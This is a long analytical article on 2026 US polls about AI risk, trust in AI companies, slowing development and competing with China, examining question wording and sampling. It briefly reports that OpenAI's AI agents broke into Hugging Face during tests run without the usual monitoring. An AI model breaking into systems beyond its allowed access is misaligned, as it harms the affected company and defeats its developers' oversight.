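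The 39% also includes the effects of anything else that happened in those weeks. The midterm campaign was under way, and people living near new data centers were complaining about the noise. Someone who came to see AI as harmful because of that noise counts toward the 39% just as someone frightened by Coxon does.

Even this much comparison is impossible for the 73% in the headline and the 55% who favor a slowdown, because neither figure has an earlier reading. Most surveys about AI are single snapshots, as Our World in Data has noted, and long-running comparable series are rare. The Annenberg Public Policy Center is better placed than most to measure a change, because its *AI W38 Topline* has answers about AI from both February–March and June–July 2026. If it asked the same questions a third time, the results could be compared with two readings from before the break-in.

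Interviewing the same people twice would be better still, since it would show who changed their minds and remove the chance differences between two samples. Ipsos could do this with its standing panel. To learn what caused the change, researchers would also need a comparison group that the news didn't reach. National news reaches every state at about the same time, so the closest they could get is people who weren't paying attention.

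### What the 69% tells us

Ipsos asked respondents whether they had followed the news about the companies' calls, and 69% said they had. That is a high share for a technology policy story less than ten days old, and it fits with the attention the subject was getting in Congress. Most respondents therefore had at least some idea of what the slowdown question was about.

The figure is probably somewhat too high, because it is easy to claim to have followed a story and some people would rather not admit that they missed it. The question also describes the news, so a respondent who vaguely remembers a headline about AI may recognize it and answer yes. "Followed" could mean anything from reading Amodei's essay to glancing at a television, and Lange doesn't report how closely people had followed the story. The figure also doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in or the resignation, which some respondents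 may have heard about without noticing the companies' calls, or the other way around.

A comparison of people who had followed the news with those who hadn't would help most. Suppose that 80% of the first group and 57% of the second worried that companies had done too little, which together would give the 73% in the headline. If, without the news, everyone would have answered like the second group, the national figure would have been 57%, and the news raised it by 16 points. But people who were already worried about AI are more likely to read about it, and if that explains the whole gap, the news added nothing. The two percentages are consistent with any effect from 0 to 16 points.

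A small gap would be more informative. If people who had missed the news were nearly as worried as everyone else, it would be hard to argue that the companies' calls contributed much to the 73%.

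## Worry that AI companies do too little to prevent harm

According to Lange, 73% of Americans worry that AI companies are doing too little to prevent serious harm. A respondent may think that the companies do very little, or that they do a lot but the danger is large enough to require more.

The 73% is the share of Americans who worry that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent harm. Distrusting AI executives, expecting a disaster and thinking the companies' safety tests are poor are separate opinions, and someone can hold any one of them without the rest. For example, a retired teacher might like the companies' leaders and be unable to name a single safety test, but still worry that the companies haven't done enough because she puts the chance of a disaster at one in twenty, which is far too high for her. She would be counted in the 73%. A man who distrusts the executives but thinks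 AI couldn't seriously harm anyone would not be. Neither would a veteran who expects serious harm from a foreign army's AI but believes American companies have done all they can, or a programmer who finds one company's checks against hacking sloppy but is satisfied with the industry as a whole.

In practice, these opinions overlap. Most people who distrust the companies probably also worry that they do too little to prevent harm, and what people expect from AI can depend on what the companies do. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, half of Americans thought such systems were very likely to cause significant harm if they lacked proper safeguards. Some of them may think harm is unlikely if the companies provide those safeguards.

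Morning Consult asked about each of these opinions separately for its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026). Respondents could agree or disagree that US AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harms of their products, that they respond quickly when a product causes harm, that they are upfront about risks, and that their leaders are credible. A company could easily do well on sincerity and badly on speed, but the Reuters/Ipsos figure combines these opinions into a single measure of worry.

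### What "serious harm to society" can mean

Respondents probably had quite different harms in mind. The best guide to these is an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, taken three weeks later, that asked 2,545 adults about a list of risks. The table shows the share who saw a "high risk" of each as AI grows, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

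| Risk | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

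The hacking figure equals the share who worry about the companies, but the two come from different samples and different questions. Even if everyone who saw a high risk of extinction (33%) also worried that companies do too little, they would make up less than half of the 73% who worried. The others must have been thinking of a different harm, or of extinction as a smaller risk that still deserves more work.

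What counts as going "far enough" depends on the harm. To prevent hacking, a company can train its models to refuse, watch for suspicious customers and keep its own tests contained, which OpenAI failed to do in July. It is much harder to say what an AI company should do to prevent job losses, other than sell less AI. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers. Someone who believes that and worries about "serious harm" isn't complaining about weak safeguards. Inequality is even further from what specialists call AI safety, and governments have more control over it than any one company does.

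The vague wording probably raised the 73% figure. A Democrat thinking of inequality and a Republican thinking of hackers can give the same answer, even though they would disagree if Ipsos asked about inequality alone. The figure is therefore good evidence of broad unease, but it can't reliably show which harm the public wants companies to work on.

The phrase "to society" also matters because people tend to see AI as a bigger danger to the country than to themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% of adults rated generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) as very or extremely risky for society, while 23% rated it that risky for themselves. So a person can be among the 73% without expecting AI to harm them personally.

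Respondents may also differ on who or what would do the harm. When a September Quinnipiac University poll made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published two days before the Reuters/Ipsos poll closed, reported that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own, so many people evidently have both fears and rank human misuse higher.

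### Why 73% are concerned about survival but 33% see a high risk

Quinnipiac's September poll produced a much higher figure for concern about extinction than the ABC News list did. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Two weeks after Quinnipiac published this, only 33% told Ipsos that there was a high risk of human extinction.

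The 40-point drop in concern between polls two weeks apart comes mostly from differences in their questions. Other 2026 polls found levels of concern between those two or lower. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. In June, Jain polled voters on whether extinction was likely.

| Answer | Share | Source |
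| --- | --- | --- |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds | Anadolu Agency |
| Very concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | ABC News |
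| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |

The shares are smaller for answers that make stronger claims. "Could potentially" means only that something is possible, and something can threaten human survival without ending it. "High risk" and "likely" describe how probable something is, so they exclude people who think extinction is possible but improbable.

Concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be. Most people would be very concerned to learn that their flight had a 2% chance of crashing, but few would say it was likely to crash. Similarly, someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade could reasonably tell Quinnipiac they are "very concerned" and tell Jain's pollsters that extinction is unlikely. It is unclear whether that person would call 10% a "high risk," because it would be very high for a medicine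 but still means humanity would probably survive.

The choice of which answers to combine matters as much as the wording. The 73% includes everyone who gave the mild answer "somewhat concerned". Quinnipiac's "very concerned" group, at 38%, is only five points larger than the group that saw a high risk. Context probably mattered too. ABC News respondents judged extinction alongside hacking and job losses, which are already happening, so extinction may have seemed remote by comparison. The dates and samples also differ, and *What does the public think about AI*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, warns that both can strongly affect results in this field.

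About a third of Americans seem to consider extinction from AI probable or nearly so, and perhaps another third find it worrying but less likely. The answer given by the 73% who worry about AI companies' efforts to prevent harm is more like the answers in the Quinnipiac poll than those in the ABC News poll, because people can say they are worried without estimating a probability.

### Trust in the companies

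In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% answered "not so much"). Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. The 74% is almost the same as the share worried that the companies do too little to prevent harm. The two groups probably overlap heavily, but the figures come from different samples, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

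In November, YouGov asked, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" (YouGov, 2026). The answers partly reflect opinions of the leaders' personalities. "In general" covers honesty, politics and the handling of customers' data as well as safety, so someone who dislikes an executive's politics could give a low rating without thinking about safety.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has a longer record but is less relevant, because it covers businesses that include banks using AI to screen loan applications and employers using it to sort résumés. A respondent might distrust them without having a view on OpenAI. In May, before OpenAI's agents broke into another company, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Trust fell most among adults under 30,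 from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Trust was highest among Republicans, but it fell among them too, from 41% to 35%.

The closest measure to the Reuters/Ipsos worry is in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). In June the polling company asked 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry:

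- 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies.
- 15% thought public interest and self-interest counted equally.
- 9% thought the proposals were mainly designed to protect the public.
- 33% weren't sure or didn't have enough information.

Only 9% chose the answer that included the words "the companies are genuinely trying to prevent harm". Among people who gave an opinion, 64% thought the companies were mostly looking after themselves. Verasight recruits some of its panel at random and some through online targeting, so these figures deserve a little more caution than those from a fully random panel. The poll came three months before Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down, and some people may have changed their minds since, in either direction.

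The 33% who weren't sure are important because many Americans will say they don't know when a poll makes that easy. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether an AI model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. If Ipsos offered no such option in September, and a third of the worried group would have chosen it, the 73% would have been about 49%. Worried people are probably less likely than others to call themselves unsure, so the drop might have been smaller, but the headline majority may depend on whether the poll offered that option.

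Many people who distrust the companies' motives also see good ones. In the CBS News poll from May, 78% thought the companies were promoting AI to give themselves more power, and 71% thought they were promoting it to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% believed both. These people might welcome a new cancer drug and still want someone to oversee the company that helped discover it.

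### Does the question invite a yes?

A skeptic could say the 73% was bound to be high because people tend to say yes when asked whether they worry that companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm, whatever the companies have done. Part of this objection concerns agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. It can come from politeness or from not caring enough to think about the answer, and it most affects questions that present only one side. Lange's paraphrase is one-sided, though the original question may have been more balanced.

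The possible damage is easy to work out. If a share *a* of respondents agree automatically and a share *t* of the rest are really worried, then:

reported share = a + (1 − a) × t

If 10% of the sample agreed automatically, a reported share of 73% gives a *t* of 70%. For *t* to be 50%, 46% of the sample would have to have agreed automatically.

A question where "yes" expresses satisfaction gives some idea of how many people agree automatically. Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked whether businesses are "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, or not", so people who agree automatically would say that businesses are doing enough. In April 2025, only 13% said so, and 73% said businesses weren't doing enough (Quinnipiac University, 2025). Automatic agreers were therefore at most 13% of respondents. If the formula uses 13%, 69% of everyone else in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is still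 worried. The limit isn't exact, because "or not" makes disagreement easier and a one-sided question may lead more people to agree automatically, but the true share would have to be more than three times as high to erase the majority.

By March 2026 the share of Americans who found businesses insufficiently transparent had reached 76%, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Agreement bias would have lowered that figure, because respondents had to answer no to criticize businesses. The question covered every kind of business and left out safety, but the result does show that about three-quarters of Americans will criticize companies over AI.

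People also raise the subject without any statement to agree with. YouGov had an AI interviewer hold open-ended conversations about AI, and 32% of respondents talked about corporate responsibility, mostly in negative terms. That is much less than 73%, as it should be, because people had to think of the topic themselves. (People who dislike AI may also have been less willing to chat with one, in which case the figure is too low.)

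It is harder to answer the skeptic's objection that people may say "not enough" about almost everyone. In the same March survey, 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, nearly the same as the figure for business. Perhaps Americans would say much the same of drug companies, airlines or their local council. A poll that used identical wording for several industries would show whether AI companies stand out, and one that let people answer "too little", "about right" or "too much" would be fairer to the companies. Without such comparisons, the 73% shows that most people are dissatisfied, but not that AI companies have done unusually badly.

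### What would show whether the worry is justified

Few respondents have seen a company's safety work firsthand, so their worry is poor evidence of its quality. To judge that quality, an independent assessor would need information from inside the companies, including which dangerous abilities each one tests for before releasing a model, whether outsiders can repeat the tests, and how often a bad result has delayed a release. The assessor could then compare companies with one another and with their own promises. Records of accidents and near misses would also help, especially if they showed how long the company took to notice each one.

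The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence about OpenAI, which admitted that its usual monitoring wasn't running on the tests that went wrong. This admission is strong evidence about those tests, much weaker evidence about OpenAI's other precautions, and no evidence about Google's or Anthropic's.

Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent harm depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, so even a thorough audit of every company wouldn't settle the question. Suppose an audit found that a company's precautions had cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%. The programmer from the four neighbors and the retired teacher might accept every fact in the audit and still disagree. The programmer might call the precautions excellent work, while the teacher might still worry because a 1% chance each year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade.

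People also have reason to worry when AI companies keep their precautions secret, even if those precautions are good, because customers can't tell which companies are careful. Brian O'Neill, the Quinnipiac computer scientist, argued in 2025 that the industry needed to do more to show how it was making sure AI would be used for good.

The companies' own leaders have partly conceded the point. Four of them backed slower development in September, and Amodei said he did so because work on the risks needed time to keep up, which suggests that the companies had not yet done enough. Industry leaders have also promised to police themselves. President Trump met several tech leaders at the White House on 29 September and said afterward that they had signed a "constitution" to do so, ABC News reported. People who suspect that the industry writes rules for its own benefit are unlikely to be reassured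 unless outsiders can check whether the signatories keep their word.

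## Safe development or staying ahead of other countries

When Ipsos asked which was more important for the US, 73% of respondents chose the safe and responsible development of AI and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. The question, probably a forced choice, did not measure how much more important respondents considered the goal they chose.

The 73% would include both someone who would accept a month's delay for better safety tests, but not if it let China pull ahead, and someone who would happily let China win. The poll doesn't measure how much of one goal people would give up for a little more of the other, such as how many months of national lead they would trade for a given cut in risk. Economists call this a marginal rate of substitution. The poll also doesn't distinguish people who see a conflict between the goals from people who think a careful country would stay ahead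 anyway.

The phrase "staying ahead" also makes the answers harder to interpret, because it assumes the US is ahead now, and few Americans think it is. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the US was, 18% called them equal and 33% weren't sure. A respondent who believed China was ahead may not have chosen "staying ahead" for that reason, even if they badly wanted the US to catch up.

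Most Americans want the US to lead in AI when a pollster asks about that alone. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world's leader, and 34% said it was somewhat important.

A 2025 Gallup survey asked about both goals. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. At least 59% of respondents must have given both answers, which is about three-quarters of those who wanted the US to lead. Many of the 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll probably think the same way.

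### Other polls with a similar choice

The closest match to the Ipsos wording comes from Fox News (2025), which asked whether the top priority for US policy on AI should be "rapid advancement" to keep a lead over China and other nations or "careful development" to address risks and effects within the United States. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together and drew 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

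Gallup asked respondents to choose between keeping the safety rules and accepting slower progress, or having the fastest possible progress and accepting fewer rules. Its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to strengthen America's long-term position in AI and other technologies. A group with that aim had little to gain from a large majority for going slower, which makes the result more believable.

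The 2025 Axios Harris poll was about companies, not countries. Axios' *Americans to business* describes a choice between developing AI slowly to get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, and developing it quickly, even if that means mistakes. Harris usually interviews members of online opt-in panels. Neither Axios, a news outlet, nor Harris, a polling company, campaigns on AI.

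TIME described the AI Policy Institute as advocating "a more cautious path" when it reported the institute's June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans. The poll offered a choice between moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI" and "a careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Because the careful option included a national security benefit, voters who cared mostly about beating America's enemies also had a reason to choose it.

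The last of these polls, *Trump and AI* (2026), is a single page of results that names neither a pollster nor a sponsor. It covers 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 15 and 16 September, the two days before Ipsos began interviewing. Its description of the sample, including the weighting by attention checks, closely follows the one in the AI Policy Institute's June toplines, so it is reasonable to guess that the poll is the institute's. But *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, has almost the same layout, and the two groups may share a supplier. The sample was probably opt-in, and the sponsor may well have been a campaigning organization. Respondents were offered only the words "safety" and "innovation" to choose between, with no mention of other countries.

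| Poll | Sample | Careful side | Fast side | Unsure or no answer | Careful side among those who chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Adults, almost certainly a random panel | 73% | 23% | 4% | 76% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Likely voters, web panels | 76% | 12% | 11% | 86% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters, random | 80% | 19% | 1% | 81% |
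| Gallup, 2025 | Adults, random panel | 80% | 9% | 11% | 90% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Americans, probably opt-in | 77% | 23% | None | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Voters, probably opt-in | 75% in each party | No figure | No figure | No figure |

In every poll, between 73% and 80% of respondents chose the careful option, regardless of who paid for the poll or how the pollster recruited people. That is unusually consistent for questions about AI. Support for the fast option varied more, from 9% to 23%, and was lowest in the two polls that let people say they were unsure. Some of the 23% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll may therefore hold that view only weakly, although differences in how the polls described the fast option could also explain the gap.

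Naming a foreign rival doesn't seem to change the national result much, but it does change which age groups favor caution. In the December Fox News poll, which mentioned China, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favor careful development. Five months later, Fox News asked whether AI rules should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 88% of voters aged 65 and over chose protection, against 66% of those under 30. The likely reason for the reversal is that older Americans are keener than younger ones on both protection and beating China, so their answer depends more on which goal the pollster sets against safety. In the Pew survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of adults under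 30.

### How far the answers move with the alternative

In *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute (2026) tested how much question wording matters. In its June poll, it asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Five questions offered a choice between oversight and a lighter approach, and three asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal. All eight let respondents say they weren't sure.

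Support ranged from 59% for government testing of models for national security risks to 78% for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. The type of question made little difference, since the five choices averaged 68% and the three proposals 65%. Wording alone doesn't explain the 19-point range, because the policies also differed. A voter could reasonably prefer testing for bioweapons to reviewing AI models as regulators review new drugs, or the reverse.

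The institute says it used split-sample experiments, in which random groups of respondents see different versions of a question. However, its toplines give a smaller number of respondents for some questions that only part of the sample answered, and no such number for these eight. Apparently everyone answered all eight, in which case the earlier questions may have influenced answers to the later ones.

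One poll illustrates how large that influence can be. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), sponsored by the technology trade group TechNet, asked 1,978 registered voters whether they preferred a single national AI policy or 50 state policies. At first 71% chose the national policy, and 75% did after a series of questions that mostly stressed the drawbacks of state rules.

The more useful results from the AI Policy Institute come from pairs of questions that kept the wording of one option and changed the other. The first four rows of the table show two such pairs. The last two rows come from the same survey and describe American advantage in different words.

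| Option | Alternative | Chose the option | Chose the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| No new data centers nearby | Data centers without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No new data centers nearby | Data centers with AI safety rules | 38% | 47% |
| Keeping AI from enemies and maintaining America's strategic advantage | Freedom for developers to innovate | 71% | 17% |
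| Helping American companies develop AI quickly | Government safety review | 19% | 69% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when a moderate alternative replaced an extreme one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of the sample chose the ban in one and declined it in the other. Their answers were consistent because they preferred rules to a ban and a ban to nothing.

The last two rows matter most for the Reuters/Ipsos result. In one, 71% chose American advantage over developers' freedom. In the other, only 19% chose the fast approach over safety review, even though the question's introduction described the fast approach as a way to "stay ahead of foreign competitors". A campaigner could use the first figure to argue that Americans put national strength first and the second to argue that they don't. Similarly, the 73% who chose safe development were choosing it over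 one particular alternative. The figure might have been much lower if the alternative had been "staying ahead while meeting basic safety standards".

The institute used opt-in panels and wrote the questionnaire itself. It reports that YouGov repeated some of the questions in 2023 and got similar answers. This is reassuring about the institute's fieldwork, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the comparison can't show how a random sample would have answered. The large swings are still believable, since any fault in the sample would affect both halves of a pair.

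### Whether the goals conflict

President Trump has said that the US "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and on 14 September Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reported his argument that it must beat China. A person who cares only about safety could agree with him. If a Chinese company that did little testing built the most powerful AI first, American safety rules wouldn't apply to it, but cyberattacks and accidents could still affect the US. Other countries might buy its systems and accept their standards, and American companies would be tempted to skip tests to catch up. On this view, the US has to lead to be safe, because a leading country has time to be careful. The 23% may therefore include people who are very worried about AI.

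This is a good argument for having a lead, but a weaker one for going as fast as possible. Let *L* be the American lead in months and *s* the delay that safety work would cause. If the rival's pace doesn't change, the US stays ahead whenever:

s < L

If the US has a nine-month lead, it can test for four months and still be five months ahead. Dario Amodei's proposal that American companies slow down by no more than their lead over China follows the same reasoning. Safe development and staying ahead conflict only when the lead is short or the safety work takes a long time. In the Pew survey, 36% think China is already ahead, so in their view the US has no lead to use for safety work.

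A lead also does nothing for safety unless the leader uses the extra time to make its AI safer. Chinese officials can make the same argument about careless Americans, and if both governments act on it, neither will pause for testing. The rival may also steal the technology and benefit from the leader's work. And the argument assumes that American companies would be more careful, although the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to an American company.

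Countries could avoid racing each other by agreeing on common rules, but Americans are less united on this than on safety. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it, after reading the objection that China would carry on without restrictions. In a May Fox News poll, 51% favored coordinating with other countries on AI and 49% favored acting independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. Some of the opposition probably comes from a general dislike of international agreements, so it doesn't show that fear of China outweighs the wish for safety.

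The opposite argument is that a country can't keep its lead without safety. OpenAI's experience supports this, since the company held back some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, and so carelessness delayed its work. A worse accident could set back a whole country. American utilities ordered almost no new nuclear reactors for three decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though orders had already been falling. Public consent also matters for AI, because companies need places to build data centers. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 21% preferred a nearby data center without AI rules to none, while 47% preferred one with rules.

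This argument is weaker in the short term because companies pay for safety now, while any benefit comes later. A careless rival that stays lucky for a few years could take the lead and use it to stay ahead. An army can also use an AI system that no hospital would buy, so customers' trust doesn't protect a military lead. And an accident in one country could turn the public against AI everywhere, which would hurt careful countries too. Safety probably does help a country lead over decades, but that doesn't resolve concerns about the next two years.

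Both arguments make the Ipsos question harder to answer. A respondent who thinks the US must lead in order to be safe could choose safety as the goal or leadership as the means. The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll came closer to offering an option that fits this view. Half of respondents (50%) said the US should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted the US to build one as fast as possible to outpace China.

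### A question with a price

To measure the trade-off, a pollster would have to name a specific safety measure and say what the country would give up for it. It might ask: "Suppose that independent testing halved the risk of a serious AI accident but delayed American companies by six months. Would you favor or oppose requiring it?" Ipsos could randomly assign each respondent to one of four versions, with a delay of one month, six months, a year, or long enough for China to take the lead. Before that, it could ask whether people expect safety work to slow the country down at all, with "not sure" as an answer.

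The 73% that Ipsos found doesn't show how much of their country's position people would give up for safety. Support for testing could be 75% if it meant a one-month delay and still 70% if it let China take the lead, in which case most people would accept almost any loss of position. Support could also fall from 75% to 35%, in which case most people would want safety only if their country lost little ground.

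Gallup's question comes closest of the existing ones because it mentions slower development. But "more slowly" could mean a delay of a week or a decade, and Gallup didn't tell respondents that another country might overtake the US as a result.

The better question would also need a larger sample. Splitting 1,277 respondents four ways leaves about 319 in each group, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 8 points. With the 4,531 adults Ipsos interviewed in June, the margin would be about 4 points. Even with a larger sample, respondents would still be guessing how they would feel about a Chinese lead they had never experienced.

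## What people mean by slowing AI down

The slowdown question in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was also about delay, though nothing in Reuters's account suggests that Ipsos specified its length. Journalists and campaigners often quote the result (55% good, 13% bad) alongside polls on whether AI is moving too fast, whether companies should pause and whether governments should ban more powerful systems. A person can hold one of these opinions and reject another.

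### Too fast, slower, paused or banned

Someone who says AI is developing too fast would prefer a slower pace but hasn't endorsed any remedy. A school principal might say it because her teachers can't keep up with how students use chatbots, and she might want more training for the teachers rather than for AI companies to slow down.

AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI development on 24–28 September, interviewing 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel online and by telephone. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the US was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. The 54% of Republicans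 who think AI is developing too fast may still agree with him that it shouldn't be slowed down.

Other pollsters found similar opinions earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and YouGov found 71% in May. The February and September figures are almost identical, even though OpenAI's agents broke into another company between the two polls. Differences in wording could hide a change, but these polls give no sign that the summer's news convinced many more people that AI is moving too fast. Semafor's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported a lower September result, with half of 1,502 registered voters saying AI was moving too fast. That poll was conducted for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, whose failed campaign for Congress the AI industry had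 opposed, so the sponsor would presumably have preferred a higher number.

In March, a slight majority told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected. People could give that answer and be pleased with the pace, as a longtime shareholder in a chipmaker might be.

Calling a slowdown a good thing goes further than disliking the current pace, because it implies that the benefits of going slower would outweigh the losses. But a respondent could welcome a small slowdown and oppose a large one. At three-quarters of the present speed, a year's progress would take 16 months, while at a tenth of the present speed it would take ten years.

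The CBS News poll published on 18 September clarifies a little what people mean by slowing AI down. It found that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs, and someone who feels both ways has good reason to want development to continue more slowly.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that just under two-thirds favored an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Such a pause would last as long as researchers needed to produce the proof, and if they never managed it, the pause would in practice be a ban.

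That result seems to conflict with the CBS News finding, but the two polls are a year apart and a campaign group sponsored the earlier one. The condition also makes the proposal easier to support, since few people want to argue for building something before anyone has shown it to be safe. In the same survey, nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third of respondents must therefore have backed both a pause and slow development, presumably because either sounded better to them than the present course.

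Some pollsters treat pausing and slowing as one idea. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that 72% of Americans supported "pausing or slowing" AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of large companies, surveyed 1,000 adults online on 18 August 2026 and did not select them at random. Its article seems to describe the same people as supporters of a slowdown in one place and of a pause in another. The 72% figure doesn't show how many would accept a complete stop.

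A ban makes the work illegal. The one in the AI Policy Institute's June poll covered AI systems more powerful than any in existence and would last until research proved such systems safe, so it was in effect a pause with the force of law. Most voters preferred it to no regulation but not to mandatory safety standards. None of these polls included a permanent ban as an option.

In the same June poll by AIPI, a far larger share, 82%, agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them, and 8% disagreed. At least 48% of the sample must have both agreed with this statement and chosen safety standards over the ban. Those answers are not necessarily inconsistent, because the statement covered only systems smarter than humans, while the ban covered anything more powerful than today's, and the standards included measures to stop AI from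 evading human control. The statement was also easier to agree with. According to AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most of the policy questions set each option against its strongest objection, but this one included no objection.

| Opinion | Poll | Dates and sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI in the US is developing too fast | Labow | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults, random panel | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
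| A slowdown would be good | Reuters | 17–20 September 2026, 1,277 adults, almost certainly a random panel | 55% good, 13% bad, 32% took no side |
| Slow AI development but don't stop it | CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Most Americans |
| Pause or slow down to evaluate each model | Just Capital | 18 August 2026, 1,000 adults, not random | 72% support |
| Pause at once until advanced AI is proven safe | Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | Just under two-thirds support |
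| Ban more powerful AI for now | AIPI | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters, opt-in panels | 63% against no regulation, 21% against safety standards |

The proposals get more drastic down the table, but support doesn't fall steadily. Support can depend more on the alternative offered, the reason given for the proposal and who is polled than on how drastic the proposal is.

### When to quote 55% and when to quote 81%

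In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of adults supported a slowdown. Among the 68% who took a side, support was 81%.

For any claim about Americans or the public, 55% is the right figure. It is a solid majority of this sample, because even if every undecided person had opposed a slowdown, opponents would have reached only 45%. The 81% covers only people with an opinion, about 870 of them, and has a margin of error of 2.7 points. It is useful for comparison with a poll that gave people no way to avoid choosing, or for guessing the result of a referendum in which the undecided don't vote. Leaving out the words "with an opinion" would produce the false claim that four out of five Americans want to slow AI down.

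The AP-NORC poll gives a reason to doubt that the undecided would split like everyone else. In that poll, 35% thought AI's pace was about right or too slow, and so had some reason to call a slowdown bad. Yet only 13% called it bad in the Reuters/Ipsos poll a week earlier. If everyone who welcomed a slowdown also thought AI was moving too fast, and everyone who opposed one did not, the undecided would include about 22 points who don't think AI is moving too fast and only 9 who do. This is a rough estimate, since the samples were different and AP-NORC apparently offered no "not sure" answer. But it suggests that many of the undecided are fairly comfortable with the current pace, and that pressing them for an answer might have lowered the 81% considerably.

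The same shortcut doesn't work on the AP-NORC results, because people who say the pace is about right do have a view. Leaving them out would make "too fast" 89% of the remaining answers.

The best-known older figure is from 2023, when Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters from its opt-in panel for the AI Policy Institute on 18–21 July that year. The difference between that 72% and the 55% in 2026 may not mean that support for a slowdown fell, because the questions offered different alternatives. A voter who opposed a slowdown but was happy with the existing speed could call a slowdown bad in 2026, but had no reason to choose speeding up in 2023.

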